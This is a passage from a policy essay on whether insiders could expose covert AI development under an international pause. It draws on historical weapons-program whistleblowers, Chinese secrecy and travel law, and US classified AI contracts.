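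The public learned the truth only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the program had existed and ordered it ended. That September, Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States acknowledging the violation. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik the following January and claimed to be the first British publication to do so. He stayed in Britain until his death in 2001, aged 64, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. Alibek moved to the United States and became a prominent adviser on defense against germ weapons.

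Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's main claims from a higher position, and inspections between 1992 and 1994 supported them. But historians do not accept everything he said. The Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that he concluded in his 1999 memoir that Soviet forces had used tularemia, an infectious disease, against German troops in the Second World War. Leitenberg rejects this claim, as well as the report that the Soviet Union had fitted its SS-18 missiles to carry germs. Alibek was born in 1950, so he could only infer what happened in the war, and an insider's inferences can be wrong even when he is reliable about his own work.

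The military institutes remain mostly secret. Russia demanded access to American facilities in return for visits to its own, then argued over definitions and procedures until the inspections stopped. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the defense ministry had spoken truthfully about its program, and that Russians could still go to prison for revealing it. Outsiders can't establish whether the military part was larger than Biopreparat. Zilinskas says it was, but Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that Biopreparat had more than half of the program's personnel.

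### Novichok

In the early 1970s, Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents now called Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that led the research, where he tested the air and water outside its facilities to make sure foreign spies could not detect traces of the chemicals.

No treaty in force forbade the work. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development, and Russia did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until January 1993. However, Gorbachev had announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons, and his diplomats were negotiating a complete ban. Mirzayanov thought the military was preparing to keep a new class of weapons outside the treaty. The closest equivalent in AI would be a state that promised to stop training larger models while secretly developing a method the promise did not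 mention.

Mirzayanov described the program in the Moscow newspaper *Kuranty* in October 1991, about twenty years after the research began and two months after a failed coup left the Soviet state close to collapse. The article drew little attention. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a second article in *Moscow News*, and Mirzayanov also spoke to an American reporter. Security officers arrested him on 22 October and held him for less than two weeks. Prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets.

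The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. Mirzayanov refused to take part, and the judge sent him back to jail for several weeks. But the prosecution's case was weak, because he had not published any formulas and the rules defining the secrets he had supposedly revealed were secret. Russia's new constitution, adopted a month before the trial, forbade courts to apply unpublished rules that affect citizens' rights. Scientists and Western diplomats also protested. In March 1994 prosecutors dropped the case, finding that he had committed no crime, and a court later awarded him compensation. He then moved to the United States.

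Outsiders could not easily check Mirzayanov's disclosure. Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist whom one of the agents had poisoned in a 1987 accident, told his story to a Russian magazine. Vladimir Uglev, who said he had helped to invent the agents, threatened to publish their formulas if Mirzayanov's prosecution continued. These accounts made Mirzayanov more credible, but they gave foreign governments nothing to test. The Chemical Weapons Convention's original list of controlled chemicals did not include the new agents. Even in 2013, scientific advisers to the organization that enforces the treaty reported having too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed.

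The proof came in March 2018, when someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the chemical as a Novichok agent, and the treaty organization's laboratories confirmed the identification. States added Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals the following year, 28 years after Mirzayanov's first article.

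### Dimona

Israel built a nuclear reactor near the town of Dimona around 1960 and later secretly built a bomb. This did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, because Israel has never joined. But Israel had assured the United States that the reactor was for peaceful purposes, and American scientists who visited during the 1960s did not find the underground plant that separated plutonium for the weapons.

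Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician in that plant from the mid-1970s until 1985. The *Sunday Times* of London later reported that about 150 of the center's 2,700 employees could enter the plant. Vanunu smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. After losing his job, he traveled to Australia, where he met a freelance journalist and agreed to tell his story to the newspaper.

The *Sunday Times* flew Mordechai Vanunu to London in September 1986 and spent weeks checking his account. Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked on Britain's weapons program, questioned him and found his answers technically convincing. His photographs showed the equipment he described. Experts estimated from his production figures that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most analysts had assumed.

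These checks gave Israel time to find him. On 30 September an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded him to travel with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. The newspaper published his story on 5 October. In 1988 an Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage after a secret trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full sentence, including nearly twelve years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners, and courts jailed him again for violating the restrictions.

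Israel probably had its first nuclear weapon by 1967, about 19 years before Vanunu's photographs gave the public detailed evidence. American intelligence had concluded long before the photographs appeared that Israel had the bomb. The photographs did not lead to inspections. Israel continued neither to confirm nor to deny that it had nuclear weapons, and because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other governments had no violation to punish. An engineer who exposed covert AI development in a state that had not joined a pause might get the same response.

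### Hussein Kamel

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision, and Iraq accepted in April 1991. A UN commission received broad powers to inspect sites and collect records, powers that no one had in the other three cases.

For four years Iraq denied that it had made germ weapons. Inspectors grew suspicious because Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. On 1 July 1995, under pressure to explain the imports, Iraqi officials admitted that they had produced germ agents but denied putting them into weapons.

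Five weeks later, on 8 August, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. He was President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programs. Before learning what he would say, Iraqi officials accused him of hiding information from them and, on 20 August, led inspectors to his chicken farm. It held boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, along with microfilm and equipment. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents and that in 1990 it had started a rushed attempt to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel.

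The inspectors interviewed Kamel in Jordan on 22 August, two days after they received the documents, so his departure had revealed a great deal before he testified. This is encouraging for a treaty with inspectors, because a government that doesn't know how much a defector will reveal has a reason to confess first. It is also hard to say how much of the discovery to credit to Kamel, since the inspectors had already obtained a partial admission without him.

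Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, on his orders. The inspectors kept this claim confidential. In 2002 and 2003, American and British officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid its weapons well, but did not mention that he had said the weapons were gone. *Newsweek* reported his claim shortly before the invasion in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its germ weapons soon afterwards.

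Kamel never found a role in exile. In February 1996 he accepted Saddam's promise of a pardon and returned to Iraq, where members of his clan killed him within days.

### Curveball

While Kamel's statement remained in UN files, another Iraqi told Western governments what they expected to hear. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped build germ laboratories on trucks, and that an accident at one had killed twelve people in 1998. The Germans passed almost a hundred reports from him to the United States, which gave him the code name Curveball.

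The Germans did not let American intelligence officers interview Curveball, the Iraqi defector who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. The one American official who met him before the war worried about his reliability, and some CIA officers warned that he might be a fabricator. However, the intelligence agencies treated other reports as confirmation of his account. One came from another defector. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already identified that defector as a fabricator but had not withdrawn his report. On 5 February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that an eyewitness had described the mobile laboratories.

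A few days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found no sign of germ work. A wall blocked the route he said the trucks had used. Satellite images had already shown the wall, but analysts had suggested it was a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive them. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job at the site in 1995 and had been out of the country at the time of the supposed accident. In 2011 he admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

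At first, Curveball was probably also motivated by his wish to stay in Germany. For the same reason, a pause treaty that promises asylum to informants would attract false reports as well as true ones. A treaty body could reduce this danger by separating the decision on asylum from the decision on whether to believe the report.

The secrecy that protected Curveball also helped his story survive. The Germans were reluctant to expose him, so the people relying on him could not test him. In a dispute over AI, a government could face the same choice between protecting an informant and letting a skeptical expert question him. It could partly avoid this choice by asking him for details that investigators can check without him, such as the location of a data center, the serial numbers of its chips and the dates of a training run.

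### How the true reports compare

| | Biopreparat | Novichok | Dimona | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Biological Weapons Convention | No treaty in force; Gorbachev's 1987 statement | No treaty; private assurances to the United States | UN resolution of 1991 |
| People who knew | Perhaps 300 officially, with many more able to guess | No reliable count | About 150 with access to the underground plant | No reliable count |
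| Time before exposure | 17½ years after signing | About 20 years after the research began | About 19 years after the first weapon | 4 years, 4 months after the resolution |
| Who received the report | British intelligence | Russian newspapers | British newspaper | UN inspectors and foreign governments |
| Evidence that supported it | A second defector, Russia's admission and inspections | Laboratory analysis in 2018 | Photographs and expert questioning | Iraqi documents and inspections |
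| What happened to the insider | Asylum in Britain | Brief jail terms; charges dropped | 18 years in prison | Killed after returning |

The Iraqi program came to light several times faster than the others, and it was the only one where inspectors were already at work when the insider left. With only one such case, their effect can't be separated from that of the defector or of Iraq's defeat in war, but inspectors could ask about gaps in the records and recognize the importance of new documents. The threat of inspections also affected the Soviet Union. In 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, the Politburo began planning to destroy its germ weapons because it expected foreign inspectors to arrive under a future chemical weapons treaty, according to the University of Maryland slides. Research on new agents continued, since laboratories were easier to disguise than stockpiles.

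Pasechnik, Vanunu and Kamel all left their countries before they spoke. Mirzayanov published while still in his, but the Soviet state was falling apart at the time. Alibek and at least two other Biopreparat scientists left only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An insider in a stable state would have less freedom to travel and less hope that prosecutors would drop the charges. Pasechnik did defect from such a state, but he was an institute director whose work allowed him to visit France. A technician who discovered a hidden training run might not have a passport.

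Pasechnik and Kamel also had access to governments or inspectors who could act on what they said. But a rival government's interests can lead it to keep a true report quiet, as Britain and the United States did in 1990, or to believe a false one. Going to a newspaper avoids this problem, but journalists usually cannot inspect a laboratory, and Vanunu was captured while they were still checking his story. An international body with its own inspectors would be better than either if the insider could reach it safely.

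An insider's report of covert AI development would be harder to check in some ways. The Soviet Union had more than a year to prepare for its first visitors, but it could not remove huge production tanks or the buildings designed to contain dangerous germs. A government with that much warning could finish a three-month training run, move the model to a few disks, delete the records and return the chips to permitted work. The remaining chips would not be evidence of a breach, so inspectors would need to arrive within weeks or have protected logs that predate the report.

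### Secrets that no insider exposed

The table can include only programs that someone eventually revealed, so it probably makes exposure look more likely and faster than it is.

This error could be large. Suppose 20 states start secret programs at the same time, and each program has a 5% chance of exposure per year. The programs would stay secret for about 20 years on average. About 11 would be exposed within the first 15 years, after an average of six and a half years of secrecy. A historian who studied only those 11 would conclude that such programs stay secret for about a third as long as they really do.

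A weapons program can avoid exposure by insiders entirely, as South Africa's did until the government disclosed it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, then dismantled them. Foreign governments strongly suspected that it had a weapons program, but no insider seems to have publicly proved it before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it in March 1993. If he had kept quiet, outsiders might still be arguing about whether the weapons had existed. The Soviet military institutes partly avoided exposure too. Scholars know that the institutes took part in the germ program, but not what most of them did.

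Some disclosures may also be missing from the historical record. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's report from the public for more than two years, and would probably have kept it secret longer if the Soviet Union had admitted the violation and ended the program privately. Other insiders may have reported violations that governments then settled in secret. An early leak could lead officials to abandon a plan before it became a large program that historians would study. These missing cases would make insiders look less effective than they are.

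The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can measure either one directly. The first is probably larger for the most closely guarded programs, since a government that has kept every insider silent leaves outsiders little to find. It matters less for whether insiders can stop a short breach, because even among the programs that were exposed, the fastest exposure took more than four years, with UN inspectors in the country for most of that time.

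## Secrecy law and AI researchers in China

An international pause on AI development would need China to join, and China's leading AI developers include private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. An engineer at one of these companies who noticed a hidden training run would first have to work out whether it was a company secret or a state secret. Disclosing a state secret could add years to the engineer's prison sentence, and the engineer might not be able to find out in advance which kind it was.

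### Who decides that AI work is secret

China passed its Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it for the second time in February 2024. The revised law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that officials have identified by legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know. The categories include defense, foreign affairs, economic development, science and technology, and anything else the national secrecy administration adds. Ross (2024) points out in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that this vague definition gives the government discretion over prosecutions.

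The secrecy administration, alone or with the relevant ministry, lists what counts as secret in each field. The Central Military Commission makes the list for military matters. Within an agency, the employee handling a matter proposes a classification, and the agency's head or a designated officer approves it.

An engineer may have no way to check whether a training run is on a list of state secrets. The rules on classification, 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), require each list to specify the secret items, their level and who may know them. But the law requires officials to publish the lists only "within a relevant scope", which need not include the public. Separate rules on scientific secrets, 科学技术部、国家保密局's *科学技术保密规定* (2015), cover matters whose disclosure could reduce China's international competitiveness in technology, which could include almost any advanced AI method.

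After a leak, officials can also decide whether the material was secret, because the law lets investigators ask the secrecy administration for a ruling. Since 2001, the Supreme People's Court has let judges convict people for sending unmarked material abroad if the senders knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security. An engineer could therefore commit a crime by sending a foreign inspector an unmarked training log.

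A pause agreement might create new state secrets, because China's secrecy law covers matters that the country has promised foreign countries to keep confidential. If the parties exchanged confidential lists of their chips, an engineer might be unable to prove that China's list was false without revealing part of it.

Regulations from China's State Council, or cabinet (国务院, 2024), forbid agencies to classify anything that the law requires them to publish. This would help an engineer only if the pause required China to publish its training runs. China's secrecy law also has no equivalent of the American ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking.

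### Whether private companies are covered

Every company and citizen in China must protect state secrets, but most private companies hold few. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A company that researches weapons must pass a government review and obtain a secrecy qualification.

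An ordinary commercial model is more likely to contain trade secrets than state secrets. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) takes this approach in its guide for AI companies, *人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南* (2024). But the legal status of a training run could change if a ministry ordered it or took it over. Documents the company produced under a classified order would take their classification from that order. The people working on it would need security vetting, and an engineer could start handling state secrets without changing jobs.

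The 2024 law also mentions "work secrets", which are matters that arise in an agency's work and are not state secrets but could have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. This wording is looser than that of the October 2023 draft, which referred to harm to an agency's functions, national security or the public interest (NPC Observer, 2024).

Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the work secrets provision binds officials, not businesses, and compares it to the American category of controlled unclassified information. This reading is reasonable, because Chinese civil servants have had a duty to keep work secrets since 2005. But a ministry official who learns that a company is breaking a pause could still face legal risk for disclosing it, because even an unclassified memo about it could be a work secret.

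### Penalties for passing secrets abroad

The secrecy law leaves prison sentences to the Criminal Law, which punishes disclosure abroad much more severely than disclosure at home.

| Conduct | Prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Disclosing state secrets, without supplying them to anyone abroad | Up to 3 years in serious cases; 3 to 7 years in especially serious ones |
| Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization or person | Usually 5 to 10 years; up to life in especially serious cases, and death in the gravest |
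| Supplying military secrets abroad, as a member of the armed forces | 5 to 10 years; in serious cases, 10 years to life, or death |
| Supplying a company's trade secrets abroad | Up to 5 years; at least 5 in serious cases |

A foreign journalist counts as a foreign person. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing an account of a censorship order to a website based in New York. Spying for money can be punished more severely. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former research engineer, whom it named only as Liu, for selling secrets to foreign intelligence agencies.

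The *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to cover "other documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security". NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, warned that the law does not define these terms and could create risks for journalists and researchers. Figures on a company's computing power could plausibly count as such data.

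Even collecting evidence is risky. Under the rules for investigating leaks, *泄密案件查处办法*, taking a secret outside its authorized scope of access counts as a leak unless there is proof that no unauthorized person learned it. An engineer who took a classified log home could therefore be found to have leaked it, even if they showed it to no one.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

In the weapons cases, insiders often spoke only after leaving their country. The Chinese government has made that harder for leading AI researchers. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit the United States because it feared data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

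By May 2026, travel advice had become a requirement for some people. Agencies had told certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not know how many people the rule covered.

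In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An insider who is allowed to travel may therefore have to leave family behind. Rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The State Council said these rules were meant to protect sovereignty, security and development interests, according to 정 (2026) in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*.

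The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about either set of travel approvals, and there seems to be no public official denial. The restrictions appear intended to keep technology from rivals, not to stop whistleblowers, but they would affect the founders and senior researchers most likely to know about a hidden training run. A junior technician could probably still travel to Thailand on vacation but would know less.

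The law sets stricter rules for staff with security clearances. They need approval for every trip abroad, and after they leave a secret post, the government restricts their travel and employment for a period.

### Rewards for reporting an employer

China does encourage some insiders to report their employers. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to set up a system of large rewards and strict protection for "whistleblowers" who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. Since December 2021, market regulators have offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per case for reports of serious violations in areas such as food, drugs and industrial equipment.

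These rewards help the central government learn what companies and local officials are hiding from it. They could work well against a company that broke a pause Beijing wanted to enforce, since the insider and the government would both want the violation exposed. But a regulator would need a Chinese law to enforce, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not cover a hidden run because they do not apply to models not offered to the public. Even if the regulator stopped the run, it would have no duty to tell the other countries in the pause.

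An insider could not use this system against a program that the government had ordered. For such a program, the rewards go to people who help keep the secret. Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) describes commendations and rewards for people who report leaks, so a colleague who saw the engineer copying a log could be rewarded for reporting it.

### Li Wenliang's reprimand

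A warning can bring punishment in China even when it reveals no state secret. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that several patients had a disease resembling SARS, the deadly respiratory illness that had spread from China in 2002. Screenshots soon circulated online. On 3 January police made him sign a letter saying that he had made untrue statements and "severely disturbed the social order". They threatened to prosecute him if he continued.

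Li was slightly wrong about the virus, which was a relative of the one that causes SARS, but the danger was real. He caught it from a patient and died on 7 February. After widespread public anger, national investigators criticized the police, who withdrew the reprimand in March and apologized to his family.

Li's case is only a loose parallel to AI whistleblowing. He was warning colleagues about infection, not accusing the government of breaking an agreement, and the police let him return to work. Zhang Zhan, who published videos from Wuhan criticizing the official response, was sentenced to four years in prison. But the timing matters for a hidden training run, because the police silenced Li within four days and the official correction took eleven weeks, nearly as long as a three-month run.

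Li's case also shows how quickly information can escape. On the day he sent his message, an emergency notice from Wuhan's health authorities was already circulating online, and ProMED, an international disease-monitoring service, used the notice to alert doctors around the world.

### The anonymous post about Huawei's Pangu model

Sensitive documents do sometimes leak from China. In 2019 a member of the Chinese political establishment gave the New York Times more than 400 pages of internal documents about the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of files from I-Soon, a private company that hacked for Chinese security agencies, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak.

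On 4 July 2025, an account called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was suspiciously similar to Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's AI laboratory, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the next day that it had built the model by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). A day later, someone claiming to work on the Pangu team published a long account of events inside the laboratory, which accused another Huawei team of renaming Qwen and DeepSeek models and presenting them as its own, according to the aggregator Feedbagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*.

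| Claim | What outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro resembles Qwen | The published weights of both models | HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, between patterns in the two models' weights |
| Huawei reused Alibaba's code | Huawei's published code | It contained an Alibaba copyright notice, and Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code |
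| A Huawei team renamed other companies' models | Nothing public | Unverified |
| The author works on the Pangu team | Details in the post about the laboratory and its staff | Unconfirmed |

The first two results, which Zhang (2025) and Tech Edition (2025) describe, are weaker evidence than they appear. Open-source licenses let companies reuse code, so the copyright notice does not show that Huawei copied the trained model. The correlation would be strong evidence only if independently trained models rarely matched so closely, and HonestAGI's method was too new to establish that. HonestAGI's author was unnamed, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

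No independent investigation seems to have established whether the second post was genuine, and Huawei does not seem to have named its author. If it was genuine, an employee was willing to publicly accuse one of China's most closely watched technology companies. If it was fake, it shows how easily a rival could invent a whistleblower. Even a genuine post would only have accused Huawei of dishonesty about a commercial product, which is much less dangerous than exposing a state's violation of a treaty.

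Outsiders could test part of the story only because Huawei had published its model, which a company hiding a training run would not do. The choice of GitHub also mattered because an American company owns it, while Chinese network operators must stop transmitting suspected state secrets, keep the records and report them to the authorities.

### Companies and military programs compared

In the comparison below, the Chinese company has no classified contracts, and the American company is in California.

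| | Chinese company | Chinese military program | American company | American classified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful recipients | Chinese regulators, if the run breaks Chinese law | Superiors and military investigators | Regulators, with legal protection for many employees | Inspectors general and congressional committees |
| Risk of telling a foreign journalist | Prison, if a court finds state or trade secrets | Prison, possibly for life, or death | Dismissal and lawsuits, and rarely prosecution | Up to ten years in prison per charge |
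| Foreign travel | Some leading staff need approval, and so do some of their families | Cleared staff need approval | Mostly unrestricted | Cleared staff must report trips in advance |

The difference between company and state insiders is smaller in China than in the United States, because the Chinese government can classify a company's work, restrict its staff's travel and prosecute them for sending secrets abroad. A Chinese engineer at a private company would still have some advantages over a military one. The company engineer would work with more people who had no clearance, might be able to travel, and could report a breach to the government if the government had not approved it.

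If Beijing had approved the company's run, most of those advantages would disappear. If a Chinese company broke a pause and nobody inside it spoke up, foreign governments could not easily tell whether the company had hidden the run from Beijing or Beijing had hidden it from them.

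## AI companies doing classified work for the US government

The US government can also bring a private company's AI work under secrecy law, usually by contract. Since 2025 it has signed agreements with the leading US developers, and some of their engineers now hold security clearances. Engineers at the same company can therefore face very different penalties for describing what they saw at work.

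### The companies' agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each to build AI prototypes. The terms became public more than a year later, after the news site The Intercept sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Contract language quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* also required the companies to brief the Pentagon on the risks of their coming models "to avoid strategic surprise". Some officials may therefore hear about a new model before the public does.

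The Pentagon then pressed the companies to let it use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* summarizes Google's terms, which leaked in April 2026. OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that xAI accepted similar terms and that only Anthropic refused.

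| Company | Permitted classified use | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | No veto over lawful operations; must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Runs its own safeguards in the cloud; its cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
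| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Similar to Google's and OpenAI's | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Refused to drop its bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk |

In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. As far as the public record shows, these agreements let the government use models the companies have already trained, and none is known to involve training a new frontier model in secret. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also wanted a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", which would probably take some extra training. OpenAI had said in February that it was not providing models with the "guardrails off".

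### What Google's staff could see

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter in April asking the company to refuse classified work. They called refusal "the only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with harmful uses, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed a deal for classified work anyway. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who later resigned, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the company never announced the deal internally and that he learned of it from a Signal group chat at 11:45 p.m.

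Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who in October defied DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, had both resigned over Google's military work. Liguori stopped working the day after the April announcement by using sick leave and vacation, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her project used AI to route electricity through power grids. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

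These resignations show that some AI researchers will give up good jobs on principle. They are weaker evidence that anyone would expose a secret program, because neither researcher revealed classified information or seems to have had any. Somebody leaked the terms of Google's contract to The Information around the time the company signed it, but no public leak seems to describe how the Pentagon has since used Google's models. Turner adds that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school.

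Resignations may also make classified teams less likely to leak. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees who sought union recognition in May demanded a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would let them act on their consciences, but it would also keep the people most likely to report a breach off the projects where one could happen.

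### An engineer who joins a classified project

Suppose an engineer who trains commercial models at a California company transfers to a classified Pentagon project at the same company. The numbers in the last row are guesses.

| | Commercial team | Classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | A job and a company account | Usually US citizenship, a background investigation that can take months, and a need to know |
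| Agreements | The company's confidentiality agreement | The same, plus a lifelong agreement with the government and official review of anything the engineer wants to publish about the work |
| Evidence within reach | Internal messages, logs, the engineer's own phone | Records on a separate network, often in a room where phones are banned |
| Lawful outside recipients | State and federal authorities, including Congress | Federal officials and members of Congress authorized to receive the information |
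| Risk of telling a journalist | Dismissal and a lawsuit | The same, plus prosecution under espionage law |
| Colleagues who can see the whole project | Several hundred | A few dozen |

Many researchers at AI companies are foreign nationals. Because of the citizenship requirement, transferring a project to cleared staff would exclude them, even if they had helped to design it.

The company's own reporting channel would also work less well, because compliance staff and directors without clearances could not lawfully hear the details. The engineer could not take those details to OpenAI's Integrity Line, for example. But the engineer could lawfully discuss a suspicion with the cleared safety researchers whom OpenAI promises to involve, if they were cleared for the same project.

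Losing a security clearance would deter an AI engineer less than it deters a government employee. An NSA analyst who loses a clearance usually loses a career, but the engineer could return to the commercial team or join another company, and might still own valuable equity. The threat of prison would be the same for both.

The engineer could still report what happened before the transfer. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A commercial training run that the company paid for does not become classified because one of its engineers later gets a clearance. But the engineer might struggle to separate what they learned before the transfer from what they learned after it, and a cautious lawyer might advise saying nothing about either without official approval.

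### SB 53's exemption for the federal government

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who thought that a lawful military use of a model could kill thousands of people would therefore not be protected by the part of the law that covers reports of danger. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

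The best defense of the exclusion is that the Constitution generally stops states from regulating the federal government. But a law that protects an employee from a private company regulates the company, so the Legislature could perhaps have protected unclassified warnings about federal projects without regulating the government.

The exclusion's scope is also uncertain. If the Pentagon uses a model to plan a cyberattack, the activity is clearly the government's. If a company trains a dangerous model under a Pentagon contract, the company might claim that the training is federal activity too, while an employee would argue that it is the company's own. No court seems to have decided the question. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the company could also rely on the contract's secrecy terms.

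The exclusion does not cover unlawful activity. If Congress had made a pause binding on federal agencies, a contract that broke the pause would be illegal, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect any employee who reported it to a suitable authority. The state's Attorney General would rarely qualify, because state officials generally have no clearance for secret Pentagon programs.

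Federal law offers the contractor's staff more. A statute on defense contractors, section 4701 of Title 10, forbids these companies to punish employees for reporting any of the following:

- a violation of law related to a defense contract;
- gross mismanagement or waste, or an abuse of authority, connected with such a contract;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The last item covers much of what SB 53 excludes. It applies to employees in any job and sets no minimum number of deaths. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who manage the contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Employees who suffer retaliation complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and can sue in federal court if that brings no relief within 210 days.

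This law has two important gaps. First, it does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, whose contractors have weaker rights. This may affect OpenAI's staff less than others, since OpenAI says that the NSA and similar agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Second, the law names contractors and grantees, so a company with another type of agreement might argue that its staff were neither. OpenAI's 2025 deal, for example, was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from most procurement rules.

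### Proposals for a single government project

Some people want the government to lead the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive tasks. It suggested long-term government contracts for the leading AI companies. Under such contracts, many researchers might stay at their companies and get security clearances.

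Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak, published a similar forecast in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site. The government has not done this. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, applies AI to scientific research and leaves the commercial developers independent.

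Supporters of a single project mainly argue that it would be more secure. A private company probably can't keep a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, while a government can vet staff, isolate machines and imprison spies. A single project would also end the race among American companies, and a president could pause development with one order.

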